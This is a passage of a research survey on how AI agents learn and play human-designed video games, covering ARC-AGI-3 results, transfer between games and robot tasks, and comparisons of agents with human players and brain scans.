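| GLM-4.6V | 513 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after reinforcement learning | 1,355 |
| Odysseus | 1,512 |

GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-4.6V played without any training on the game. They presumably know from text who Mario is and that he can jump on most enemies, but that knowledge isn't enough to time a jump. Qwen sometimes couldn't tell Mario from an enemy. To improve this, Shi and colleagues took about 5,000 frames from two walkthrough videos, had a stronger model describe each scene and suggest an action, and trained Qwen on the answers. This step alone did not improve Qwen's play, but reinforcement learning worked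 better after it. Odysseus is Qwen after both stages of training.

Odysseus also did better than the original Qwen model in situations outside its training. It got 32.2% further from hand-picked starting points in its five training levels, and 41.5% further from starting points in five levels it had never played. Across all 32 levels of another game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the improvement was 23.1%. These gains are much smaller than the more than fivefold improvement from the start of the training levels, so a good deal of what the model learned was probably specific to situations it had practised.

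These figures compare Odysseus with the same model before reinforcement learning, not with a network trained from scratch, so they don't show that human text and images caused the transfer. Redrawing Mario, the pipes and the enemies would help test this. If the pretrained model's lead then disappeared, the lead must have come from recognising them. If it remained, something more general, such as better vision or a sense of how objects move, would be a likelier explanation.

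### Games without familiar pictures

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of machine intelligence, took the opposite approach and commissioned games with as few familiar cues as possible. In these games, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo action and the ability to click on a cell, and gets no explanation of the rules or the goal. Models are told only, in their prompt, that they are playing a game and should win.

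The designers could rely on four kinds of basic knowledge: that objects persist and collide, that shapes have properties such as an inside and an outside, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. They had to avoid numbers, letters, recognisable pictures such as keys and flowers, and cultural conventions such as green for "go". They kept the games' working titles private because a title could reveal what to do. Each game also had to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. To check this, the designers asked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions. If so, the games were probably too similar.

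These rules remove roughly what Dubey and colleagues hid when they drew a key as a plain block, but much of the design for human players remains. The first level of each game is easy and teaches the controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. This test shows that some people can solve each game, but not that most people would solve them all.

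### Counting moves

The score measures how many moves an agent needs compared with people who completed the same level:

level score = (human moves ÷ agent's moves)²

If the human figure is 10 moves, an agent that finishes the level in 20 gets 25%. The test stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of moves, so the lowest score for finishing a level is 4%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the five levels contribute 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the score, in order. An agent's score for a game can't exceed the combined share of the levels it completes, so it can't make up for a missed level by being very quick elsewhere.

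Only moves in the game are counted, not thinking, and this favours a player that works things out before acting over one that learns by trying.

In March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. When outside researchers built a system of instructions and tools around Opus 4.6, its score on a variant of one public game rose from 0% to 97.1%, but with the same system it stayed at 0% on another game. The model could read the screen and carry out a good strategy but didn't find one for itself, so failure to see the grid was not the main reason for the low scores.

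### What GPT-6 Astra did

By September 2026, this had changed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two set-ups that differ in what the model could remember. In the standard set-up, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write, and its best score was 62.7%. In the other, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, with older parts compressed, and scored up to 99.9%.

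The comparison with people comes from a run of the second kind that scored 98.6%. Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The human figures come from about 500 members of the public, whom the foundation did not select for skill at puzzles. The median for each level includes only people who completed it, so the comparison is with the typical successful player.

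Memory greatly affected Astra's score. With its reasoning setting at "none", the model scored 35.2% in the standard set-up and 96.7% when it kept its hidden state. Much of the apparent difficulty with understanding a strange game in the standard results must therefore come from failing to keep track of the game.

Astra handled objects without names by recording positions, rules and plans in shorthand. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours that identify two mechanisms. Another note gives the turn, the player's coordinates, what the player is carrying and which way it faces. Like EMPA's theories, the notes describe a game as objects and rules, but Astra made up the notation.

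This is strong evidence that a current model can learn an unfamiliar game without familiar pictures or names, as people did in EMPA's games of plain squares. The weak results in *TextAtari* and the first ARC-AGI-3 scores therefore don't reflect what such models can do now.

A model that does well without familiar cues may still be misled by false ones. People can solve the ARC-AGI-3 games, but in the game with the princess they walked straight to her and missed the hidden rewards. Testing whether Astra has the same weakness would require drawing keys, coins and flames in misleading places on an ARC-AGI-3 game and comparing Astra's moves in the altered and original versions.

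It is also unclear how unfamiliar the games were to Astra. ARC Prize suspects that developers' training data covered its two earlier tests. In one check, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches those tests' colour code, although the prompt didn't include it. The ARC-AGI-3 games in Astra's test were not public and were designed to differ from the public ones. But ARC Prize doesn't say whether Astra had practised on similar games. If it had, it could have learned their common conventions, much as a person does after playing a few.

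### Expectations from arcade games

A player can still interpret a game as a familiar kind of game when it has no recognisable pictures. In a separate test, Astra could write and run code while it played. For a maze-like game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote programs named "maze_solver", "combat_solver" and "patrol_solver". The screen showed only coloured cells, so the model supplied the ideas of mazes and combat itself. Those ideas suited this game, and Astra checked its predictions against what happened.

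A wrong guess of this kind can cause one error after another. For example, a model might mistake a bar at the bottom of the grid for the paddle in *Breakout*, when the bar shows how many moves are left. It might then use up moves trying to steer the bar, attribute its failure to bad timing, and write in its notes that the paddle responds slowly. On the next turn, it would treat that note as a fact about the game.

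Such errors lower the score sharply. If an error doubles the number of moves on every level, the score falls to 25%. If it leaves the model stuck on the second of five levels, the score can't exceed 1/15, or about 7%.

A strong expectation also takes longer to correct. Suppose the model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the familiar rule, and each surprising event is ten times as likely under the true rule as under the familiar one. The model then needs three such events to reach even odds, where a player with no preference between the rules would have started. It may not see three, because it also uses the familiar rule to decide what to try, as the false warning led the player to avoid the green squares.

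## What carries over from human-made games to other tasks

An expectation from outside a game can hurt a player, but researchers who train agents on many games hope that what the agents learn will help them elsewhere. If human-made games pass on generally useful expectations, agents trained on them should do better at new tasks.

### How researchers measure transfer

Transfer is the effect of training in one game or task on performance in another. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (2026) describes the transfer value from game G to game H as how much, on average, training on G teaches a model about playing H. The simplest way to measure this is a zero-shot test, in which the agent doesn't practise on H at all:

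zero-shot transfer = score on H after training on G − score on H before training on G

Rusu and colleagues tested their Atari agents without practice on other versions of the same games. Such a test can miss useful knowledge. For example, an agent may have learned when to jump but not know which button makes it jump in H. Researchers therefore also fine-tune agents, which means training them a little on H, and compare them with agents that start H from scratch:

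relative improvement = (fine-tuned score − from-scratch score) ÷ from-scratch score

Relative figures can make a small gain look large. If an agent's success rate rises from 10% to 15%, the relative improvement is 50%, but the agent succeeds in only one more attempt out of every twenty.

Positive transfer shows that an agent learned something that isn't specific to G, but not that what it learned is human-like. The left agent in *Door Key*, which goes to whatever object is on the left, would transfer perfectly to a new game that happened to put the useful object there.

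### Reading the controller on the screen

*NitroGen* is an agent cloned from 40,000 hours of internet video of people playing more than 1,000 games. Its makers used videos in which the player's software draws a gamepad in a corner and lights up the pressed buttons. They extracted the actions in four steps:

1. A program compared 25 frames of each video with about 300 pictures of common controllers to find the gamepad.
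2. A network read the joystick positions and buttons from pairs of consecutive frames. In a check against recorded inputs, it got 96% of button states right.
3. The researchers kept only stretches in which the player was doing something at least half of the time. This cut the collection from 71,000 hours to 40,000.
4. They covered up the gamepad before training the agent, which could otherwise have read the player's actions off the screen, much as the driving network relied on the brake light.

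To measure transfer, researchers left one game out of an agent's training data, then fine-tuned the agent on recordings of that game. They compared it with a network of the same architecture trained from scratch with the same recordings and amount of computing. Pretraining on the other games improved task completion by 10% on average in a dungeon game seen from above at an angle, and by 25% in a 3D action role-playing game.

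The "up to 52%" figure is the relative improvement on combat tasks in the role-playing game, after fine-tuning on 30 hours of recordings. In the same game, the improvement was 25% on navigation tasks and 5% on tasks that depend on the game's own mechanics. This is roughly what one would expect if the agent had learned conventions that many games share. But action role-playing games also made up 35% of the training hours, more than any other genre, so the agent may have had more practice at similar fights. Because the agent learned by copying people, its gains also reflect both what the games have in common and how people play them.

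*Player-1* reports that NitroGen, without fine-tuning, completed none of the 300 *Minecraft* tasks it was tested on. This result is a poor measure of its skill, because NitroGen can't follow written instructions and so had no usable information about which task to do.

### From desktop games to robots

In *D2E* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025), the new tasks were not games at all. The researchers took a small vision-language model with a billion weights and trained it on 259 hours of people playing desktop games with a keyboard and mouse. A second version also trained on about 1,000 hours of YouTube videos, for which another network had worked out the players' actions. They then trained both versions on robot tasks, along with a copy of the original model that had seen no game recordings. The success rates, in percent, were as follows:

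| Robot task | No game recordings | 259 hours of recordings | With YouTube videos added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm (LIBERO) | 84.8 | 96.6 | 92.2 |
| Simulated arm (Meta-World) | 19.9 | 25.0 | 24.8 |
| Real arm moving a cube into a box | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Simulated navigation (CANVAS) | 75.3 | 75.3 | 83.3 |

Nearly all of the LIBERO gain came from its longest tasks, where success rose from 54.2% to 93.6%. The real arm made 30 attempts with each model, so its gain was three more successes, which could be chance.

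The comparison shows that recordings of games helped, but it does not show that the games' design helped. Choi and colleagues suggest that the recordings taught the model how visual input corresponds to motor commands. If so, 259 hours of recordings of people dragging files around a desktop might also have helped, but they did not test this. It is hard to see how an expectation such as "keys open doors" would help a robot arm put a cube in a box.

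### From *Snake* to mathematics

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on games transfers to mathematics. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, on two tasks with 36,000 examples each. One was a version of the arcade game *Snake* in which two snakes compete for apples and the model names the best and worst next moves. In the other, called Rotation, the model sees two views of an object and decides whether it has turned by 90 or 180 degrees.

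The model's average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems with pictures rose from 47.7% to 50.6%, and its average on two sets of geometry problems rose from 44.8% to 57.1%. Neither training task contained such problems. The model's total score on seven Atari games also rose, from 1,253 to 2,251, but 700 of the extra points came from *Ms. Pac-Man*. Its *Pong* score did not change, and its *Breakout* score fell from 9 to 0.

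Xie and colleagues varied the *Snake* training to find out what mattered. These are average accuracies on mathematics, geometry and questions about 3D scenes:

| *Snake* training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1 |
| Random moves count as correct | 49.4 |
| Model imitates example answers instead of learning from reward | 47.2 |
| No advice on how to reason | 59.5 |
| Board described in words, without a picture | 59.6 |
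| Full version | 62.3 |

The model barely improved when the reward was unrelated to the game, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. Most of the gain remained without the reasoning advice written by another language model. Most also remained when the model never saw the board, so the game's appearance contributed little.

Training on Rotation alone improved performance in mathematics and geometry about as much as training on *Snake* did, even though Rotation has no opponent, no levels and almost none of the other features that designers add for players. The model trained on *Snake* did better on problems about coordinates, while the one trained on Rotation did better on problems about angles and lengths. The simplest explanation is that both tasks gave the models practice in spatial reasoning.

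### When practice in one game hurts in another

A model can also learn habits that lower its score elsewhere. Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Gym-V*, trained separate copies of the same Qwen model on four games and tested each copy on all four. In *FrozenLake*, the player crosses ice while avoiding holes. In *2048*, the player slides numbered tiles so that equal ones merge. *Minesweeper* involves finding hidden mines, and *Sokoban* pushing boxes to marked places. The table shows how each copy's score changed from the original model's, multiplied by 100:

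| Trained on | *FrozenLake* | *2048* | *Minesweeper* | *Sokoban* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FrozenLake* | +97.4 | −2.7 | +6.5 | +8.6 |
| *2048* | +25.7 | +6.0 | +3.7 | +7.0 |
| *Minesweeper* | +45.0 | +1.0 | +41.3 | +9.6 |
| *Sokoban* | +35.4 | +0.9 | +5.1 | +26.3 |

Training on one game helped with another in 11 of 12 cases. The exception was the model trained on *FrozenLake*, which got worse at *2048*. Meng and colleagues suggest it had learned a "default strategy" of cautious local moves, which doesn't suit a game where every move rearranges the whole board. They offer a similar explanation for single-question puzzles, where training on geometry lowered scores on algorithmic tasks by 1.1 points. Many geometry questions can be answered by reading a number off the picture, while the algorithmic tasks take several steps. Both explanations are plausible, but Meng and colleagues infer them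 from the scores, not from what the models did.

They also conclude that training on varied tasks transfers broadly, while narrow training can hurt. To rank the puzzle categories, they add up the gains from training on each one, including gains on new puzzles of the same category. "Cognition", which they consider varied, comes first with 33.1 points. Without each category's gain on itself, "Cognition" falls to fifth of six. Geometry comes last either way, so the evidence that narrow training can hurt is stronger than the evidence that variety helps.

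Training on a single game has sometimes transferred surprisingly well to others. In *What Makes a Good Move?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) trained three models on only 1,024 positions from *2048*, rewarding moves that tended to lead to more points over ten decisions. They tested the models on GameWorld, a collection of 170 tasks in 34 games. The smallest model's average progress on the tasks rose from 13.3% to 36.9%. The middle-sized model went from 8.2% to 49.7% in running games, which have little in common with the sliding tiles of *2048*.

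The models may have learned something much simpler than strategy, such as giving a valid command and trying another when the screen stops changing. Before training, the middle-sized model did far worse at running games than the smallest one, which scored 28.4%, so its main problem was probably not the difficulty of the games. Yang and colleagues list limited generalisation across source games as a weakness. Training on a larger collection can also help. The models in *Game2Player* (2026) gained more than 20 points on GameWorld, which shares no games with their training data.

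### Training on generated games

If the games' human design matters, it would be useful to know how agents do without it. Liu, Wu and colleagues took a step toward this in *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (November 2026), replacing the human players and most of the programmers. A coding agent built on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 41 Roblox games, each with a scripted player that reads positions from the game's internal state. Other scripts played *Minecraft*. The researchers then trained a vision-language model with 4 billion weights to imitate 150 hours of successful play from both sets of scripts.

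The researchers tested this model on ViZDoom, a research version of the shooting game *Doom*, which was not in its training data. It earned an average reward of 12.92 over four maps. Game-TARS, which also had no training on *Doom*, earned 14.54. That agent was trained on about 22,000 hours of mostly human play, then with reinforcement learning. GPT-5, a general-purpose model, earned 11.32.

The new model came close to Game-TARS with less than a hundredth as much gameplay, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of game design from that of data volume. The two agents also differ in size, training method and the players they copied. The generated games were also related to the test. Liu and colleagues chose which skills to train partly by looking at public benchmarks, and the training games include "Line defense", "Center defense" and "Maze battle", names similar to those of the ViZDoom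 maps "Defend Line", "Defend Center", "Battle 1" and "Battle 2".

A second experiment did control the amount of data. Two copies of one model each trained on 8.7 hours of *Minecraft* recordings, one with human players and the other with scripted players doing the same tasks. On 136 new tasks, the copy trained on scripted play led by 10 to 18 percentage points throughout training and finished at 53.3%. Another copy trained on 40.4 hours of human play reached only 40.6%, so the type of player mattered more in this experiment than the amount of play. Because all the recordings came from *Minecraft*, the experiment can't show what the game's design contributed.

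The generated games are also fairly conventional, with arenas, laser beams and platforms to jump between. People specified them after surveying popular games, and the model that programmed them had been trained on human text. The results therefore show that an agent can do without human players, but they leave open whether it needs human ideas about games.

One result suggests that an agent can carry a convention into a new game. A model trained only on dodging games scored 0.74 in *Last Stand*, a survival game in which the player can fall. When Liu and colleagues added running and jumping games to the training, the score dropped to 0.43 because the model kept moving forward and fell sooner. When they instead added combat games, which reduced the share of dodging games by the same amount, the score was 0.81. This result is more direct evidence of a default strategy than the *Gym-V* scores,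 and the model's tendency to move forward resembles the *CoinRun* agent's habit of running right. Liu and colleagues did not check whether people who had just played running games made the same mistake, so it is unknown whether this tendency is human-like.

### A comparison that would isolate human design

To measure what human design contributes, a researcher would need two sets of games that differ only in their conventions. One set would follow the usual conventions, while the other would keep the same rules, rewards and number of objects but reassign pictures and directions at random in every game. A key might open doors in one game, kill the player in the next and do nothing in a third. Drawing every key as a turnip would not be enough, because that would still be a consistent convention.

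Two copies of the same network would then train from random weights, one on each set, for the same number of steps and with the same computing budget. Afterwards, both would play new games of both kinds without practice:

effect of design = (conventional copy's score − scrambled copy's score, on new conventional games) − (the same difference on new scrambled games)

Suppose the conventional copy scores 70 on new conventional games and 45 on new scrambled ones, while the scrambled copy scores 50 on both. The conventional copy leads by 20 points on conventional games and trails by 5 on scrambled ones, so the effect is 25 points. If conventional games were just better practice in general, the conventional copy would lead on both kinds of game, and the subtraction would remove that advantage. To find out whether the conventions had made the agent human-like, the researcher would also need games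 in which those conventions mislead people, such as the one where players walked straight to the princess.

No published study appears to have done this, though some come close. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) trained agents on computer-generated levels and tested them on human-designed ones. Agents did about equally well on both in one game and never won a human-designed level in another, but both kinds of level had the same objects and rules. *GameSmith* (2026) compares training language models on games with the same amount of training on other reasoning problems, using solutions from the same teacher model. This isolates the effect of the games, but not of their conventions.

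The closest experiments use a puzzle in which the player uncovers tiles on a grid, trying to find all the red ones while revealing as few others as possible. In *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020) arranged the red tiles in chains, trees and loops according to simple rules. They also had a neural network generate boards with similar statistics but without those rules. People did better on the rule-based boards, while agents did better on the others, even though the researchers had trained a separate agent on each kind.

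Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases*, went further and built people's expectations into the boards. They showed a person a four-by-four board with one tile hidden and asked what colour it should be if a very simple rule had produced the board. The next person saw the result with a different tile hidden, and so on. After many steps, the boards that came up most often were those people found most natural. A network again produced a matching set of boards.

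An agent trained for a million rounds on the human boards alone still did better on the machine-made ones, while people did better on the human ones. The agent's results became more like people's when it also had to predict numerical representations of people's written descriptions of the boards. Template descriptions that only listed the red tiles had a smaller effect. In this puzzle, then, training on reward alone did not give the agent the human expectations built into the boards, but adding human language helped. This is some evidence against the idea that human-made games make reward-trained agents human-like, though the agent was a small network and a sixteen-tile board has no keys, enemies or goals to recognise.

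The full comparison should now be much easier to run. In *PlayTrain* (2026), a language model writes games and can alter them on request, and both people and reinforcement-learning agents can play them. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) already has games that break common expectations, such as one where stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but it uses them to test agents, not to train them.

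## Whether agents learn and play the way people do

The red-tile experiments could detect human expectations because the researchers had built those expectations into the boards. Ordinary games may not contain them, so researchers usually compare agents with people by looking at how each plays. A long-standing method is to show recordings to human judges and ask which player is the person.

### Human judges

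*Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to a modern 3D video game. Players had to cross a map of about 500 by 320 metres to reach a container in one of 16 places, which was marked on a small on-screen map. The researchers disabled jumping and fighting, so players could only move. They recorded seven people who knew the map well and trained two agents by reinforcement learning. Judges then compared videos and said which looked more human. Reaching the container reliably was not enough to make an agent look human.

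Because human judges are slow and expensive, the researchers also trained six networks to do the judging, using recordings labelled with who had actually played, not human opinions. The best networks agreed well with the human judges about which videos showed people and which showed agents, but not about which agents looked more human. Some networks received the full picture and others only the player's position. Those given only positions were less accurate but still learned to tell people from agents, so an agent's route and pace alone help distinguish it from a person.

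Small, unintended details of a recording can also let a judge pick out the human players without looking at how they found their way. The human players had to end each recording by hand, so they stood still for a moment at the end. Devlin and colleagues cut the last one to three seconds of those videos to remove this clue.

Two years later, an agent did pass a test of this kind. In *Navigates Like Me* (2023), Milani, Juliani and colleagues report that judges could not reliably tell videos of the agent from videos of a person playing, though older agents still failed.

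Passing as human is weak evidence of why an agent acts as it does. For instance, while the key in *Door Key* is always on the left, videos of an agent that seeks the key look the same as videos of one that goes left. Simulated hands also fooled judges more often when restricted to human movements, even though their reward was the same. Failing is weak evidence too, since an agent could choose its route for the same reasons a person would and still fail because it turns the camera too sharply.

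### Coloured squares in a brain scanner

To compare how people and agents learn, researchers need a game that is new to both and a record of every step. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from an earlier study in which 32 people each played six small games in a brain scanner. Every object was a coloured square with an abstract symbol, and players were told that the colours and symbols gave no clue to the rules. Each game had nine levels, and later levels introduced new objects or effects. People played each level for 60 seconds, restarting whenever they won or died, and then moved on whether or not they had won.

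The games' rules are less strange than their graphics. In one game, the player pushes boxes into deadly holes to reach a key and then a door. Another imitates the puzzle game *Lemmings*, in which small creatures walk to their deaths unless the player digs them a safer path.

The researchers compared people with three kinds of machine player:

- Eight large reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. Five came from the Qwen 3.5 family and three from DeepSeek. Each received the colours and positions of the objects as text, along with general advice about how such games work and how to discover their rules. It could reread its earlier reasoning, but its weights never changed.
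- Two deep reinforcement learning agents, which trained on the games themselves. One, DDQN, belongs to the DQN family. The other, EfficientZero, learns to predict how the game will change and uses this to plan. The researchers tried 256 combinations of training settings per game for each agent.
- EMPA, which already has the language in which the games are written and only has to find the right rules.

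A reasoning model first has to work out which square it controls. DeepSeek V3.2 pressed "up", saw that the dark blue object had moved up, and inferred that this was the player. After a gold object later killed the player, the model wrote that "the object is called GOLD, which might be a treasure", and then considered that it might be an enemy. So even the name of a colour can be a semantic cue for a model trained on text.

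### How fast people and models find a solution

The main comparison uses the number of steps a player takes to win a level for the first time. To compare whole sets of results and not only averages, Botos and colleagues used the earth mover's distance. Imagine each player's results as a pile of earth spread along a line. The distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other:

work = share of the earth moved × how far it moves

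They used a logarithmic scale for positions on the line, so going from 10 steps to 20 counts as much as going from 100 to 200.

Suppose people always need 100 steps for their first win. An agent that always needs 200 is at a distance of ln 200 − ln 100, or 0.69. Another agent wins half of its levels after 10 steps and half after 1,000. Its average on a logarithmic scale is 100 steps, the same as people's, so comparing averages would show no difference. Its distance is 2.30, because each of its wins is that far from people's.

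| Player | Distance from people's first wins | Levels solved | Median steps for each later win |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 75% | 32 |
| Eight reasoning models | 0.28 to 0.65 | 11% to 65% | 45 to 88 |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 64% | 34 |
| DDQN | 3.07 | 28% | 189 |
| EfficientZero | 3.22 | – | 40 |

The closest model to people was DeepSeek V4-Pro, at 0.28, and the only model further from people than EMPA was DeepSeek V4-Flash. Assuming the distances use natural logarithms, which fit the study's other figures, an agent would score 0.28 if each of its wins took about 1.3 times as long as people's. DDQN's distance of 3.07 corresponds to wins that took more than 20 times as long.

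These distances include only levels that a player eventually won. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, solved 11% of the levels but was still closer to people than EMPA, which solved 64%. A player that wins a few easy levels quickly can therefore look human by this measure. Even DeepSeek V4-Pro solved at most 55% of the levels, since it was not among the three models that solved the most.

The solve rates are also hard to compare. The 75% figure appears to cover every level people saw, and people moved on after a minute even if they had failed. A model had to win a level twice in a row before it could try the next one, so if it got stuck early, it never reached the later levels.

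Much of the models' success depended on writing out their reasoning. When the researchers switched off this reasoning, DeepSeek V3.2's solve rate fell from 65% to 18%, and no model solved more than 31%.

### Predicting brain activity

A model can find solutions as fast as people while processing the game differently, so the researchers compared the networks' internal activity with brain scans from 21 of the 32 people. They gave each model the same sequence of game states a person had seen, without letting it play, and recorded its internal activity at each step. They fitted a regression to predict the person's brain signal from this activity and tested it on levels left out of the fitting. The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured signals, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

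In the brain's visual areas, the best models reached correlations of about 0.07 to 0.10, while the best of the other agents stayed below 0.015. The models' correlations were also higher in the frontal, parietal, motor and striatal regions, usually by a factor of about ten.

Several controls make an accidental match less likely. The regression also included the buttons pressed, the game and level, and the time, and the researchers credited a model only with what it added to these. Trained networks predicted brain activity 6.4 to 6.9 times as well as networks of the same design with random weights, so the architecture alone explains little of the result. The random-weight networks did about as well as the reinforcement learning agents. Shuffling the order of the network's activity within a game or level also lowered the scores substantially.

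A correlation of 0.10 accounts for only 1% of the variation in the signal. Studies of people listening to stories report correlations of similar size, but for these games nobody knows how much of the signal a perfect model could predict. Researchers usually estimate this by comparing scans of people who experienced the same thing, but almost every player in these games took a different path within 10 to 15 steps.

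The match also seems to reflect how the models represent the current state of the game rather than how they learn or plan. Removing the advice from the prompt or cutting the game history to a tenth made little difference. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B predicted brain activity best, but a different model had the first wins most like people's.

Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Alignment of Reasoning and Action Representations from Vision-Language and Action Models*, analysed scans of all 32 people using models that see the game's pictures. Vision-language models without any instructions reached an average correlation of 0.029 across the cortex, compared with 0.013 for EMPA and 0.005 for DDQN. However, the analysis represented EMPA with only eight numbers per moment and DDQN with only the mix of actions in each run. The newer models still did better when Oota and colleagues reduced their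 activity to eight numbers too. Because both studies used the same recordings, the second confirms the method more than the finding for people in general.

They also tested two models with extra training on operating computer interfaces. For one of them, this training included games. With the same prompts, these models predicted brain activity about as well overall as the ordinary vision-language models, though the extra training changed which parts of the activity accounted for the match between model and brain.

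### What could have made the models resemble people

Training on these games was neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to resemble people. The reasoning models discovered solutions at a human pace, although their weights did not change during the experiment. DDQN and EfficientZero trained on the games using the games' rewards, and they were the least like people.

Human-made games in general may still have contributed. The models were presumably trained on a great deal of text about games with keys, doors and enemies, and some of the test games copy well-known ones. Descriptions of the test games are also public and could be in the training data. Botos and colleagues warn that they could not control for what the models had learned from text.

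EMPA came fairly close to people's pace without any human text or recordings, using only the assumptions about objects that its programmers wrote down. This suggests that knowledge of particular games isn't essential. The models may have absorbed similar assumptions from text about ordinary life, text about games, or both. A researcher could test this by comparing a model trained on the full collection of text with one trained on the same collection with all discussion of games removed.

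### Exploring

Some reasoning models find a winning route about as quickly as people do. Other comparisons from 2026 found larger differences between agents and people in how they explore, whether they build on a success, and which goals they choose when nobody sets one.

*Learn2Play Bench* compares how much players change their approach between attempts at the same text game. Its measure of similarity is:

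similarity = 2 × number of matching actions ÷ total number of actions in both attempts

If two attempts have ten actions each and six actions match in order, the similarity is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.6. People averaged 0.54 and agents 0.66, so the agents repeated themselves more. After an attempt that went worse than the one before, people set a new personal best on the next attempt in 13 of 39 cases (33%), and agents did in 52 of 238 (22%).

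The comparison is biased towards people, though. It includes only the three people with the highest peak scores in each game, and choosing players by peak score favours those who set new records. The average peak score across all the people who took part was lower than that of nearly all the agents. The agents were six versions of Claude Opus 5 with different kinds of memory, and one had no memory of earlier attempts, which would make any player more likely to repeat them. The people had only 39 setbacks, so the difference in recoveries could also be due to chance.

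Individual cases suggest why an agent might stop exploring. In a game about combining gems, one agent saw one combination fail and wrote itself an instruction never to try a whole class of combinations, including one that would have worked. A person may draw the same hasty conclusion, but the agent reread its instruction before every later attempt.

To study exploration, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, asked people to say everything they were thinking while they played ARC-AGI-3 games. They compared recordings of 144 successful games by 64 people with language models' published reasoning and notes from 119 successful games. The models ran inside systems that help them store experience, build theories of the game or test those theories.

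| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Games with an analogy to something outside the game | 25.7% | 21.8% |
| Games with a rough description of a rule, without exact details | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Information-seeking actions that test a hypothesis | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| Information-seeking actions that explore without a hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| Failed plans from which the player recovered | 91% | 89% |

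Both people and models drew analogies between new games and ones they already knew. One person thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in *Mario* games, tried it and dropped the idea. One model compared a game to peg solitaire, and another model compared a game to *Lights Out*, a puzzle about switching off a grid of lights.

People were much more willing than the models were to click on something just to see what it did. They also described rules more loosely. A person might say that an enemy follows the player's path, while a model might record the exact rows of a patrol and the number of moves it takes. Some of this contrast may come from the set-up, because a system that asks a model to state and test theories will produce more hypotheses and more exact rules. The models also combined several purposes in 35.5% of their information-seeking actions, and some of those probably included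 open-ended exploration.

The similar recovery rates don't contradict *Learn2Play Bench*, because Liu and colleagues counted any later correction of a plan as a recovery and included only games the player won. They also relied on another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to label the purpose of each action, though a researcher who checked 30 of the labels found no mistakes.

### Building on a win

People who have beaten a level usually beat it faster the next time. In the brain-scanner games, people took a median of 32 steps in later wins, while the reasoning models took between 45 and 88. Some of the smaller models repeated their first winning route exactly, even after writing down a shorter one. For example, a model that had gone to the door, back for the key and to the door again might repeat the whole route. This habit was weaker in larger Qwen models and almost absent in DeepSeek's, so it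 is probably not a fixed property of language models. EMPA and EfficientZero did nearly as well as people in later wins, although EfficientZero took far longer to get its first wins.

Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, followed 32 people through at least 11 rounds each of one of three games. Two were *Four in a Row* and a small version of *Othello*, and in the third the player places walls to trap a cat. Each game has an obvious but often poor move. In *Othello*, beginners like to flip as many discs as they can, which may leave them with few good moves later. The researchers call a position a trap if the obvious move is much worse than the best one, and calculate:

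trap avoidance = traps where the player chose something better than the obvious move ÷ all traps

A player who meets 20 traps and does better than the obvious move in 15 of them scores 0.75. The typical player's score rose within the first ten rounds. Other measures also rose for most players. For instance, all 12 *Four in a Row* players more often chose the move that a program calculated to be best.

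Four language-model agents designed to learn from their own experience also improved at times, but their gains were irregular and often disappeared. They wrote themselves sensible advice, such as to keep their options open in *Othello*, but didn't reliably check their next move against it. Some also miscalculated where a piece would land in *Four in a Row*, an error that strategic advice can't make up for. The human groups had only 9 to 12 players per game, so they are better evidence of whether people improve than of how fast. Guo and colleagues also left out agents trained by reinforcement learning, whose weights retain what they have learned.

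### Choosing what to learn

In all of these games, the goal is to win, even when the player has to discover what counts as a win. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, removed the pressure to win. Players learn to brew six potions, each from two or four ingredients in a fixed order. In every round, they choose a potion, try a recipe and see whether it worked. After 144 free rounds, they take an unannounced test on all six potions.

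The researchers measured how evenly players spread their choices with entropy:

entropy = −(sum over the potions of p × ln p)

Here p is the share of rounds a player spends on a given potion. A player who always picks the same potion scores 0, and one who divides the rounds equally among all six scores ln 6, about 1.79. The table compares 175 people with 50 runs of each model. Centaur is a language model trained further on the results of psychology experiments.

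| Player | Chose the same potion again | Entropy | Correct in free rounds | Correct in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 1.67 | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 1.51 | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 0.12 | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 0.12 | 7% | 16% |
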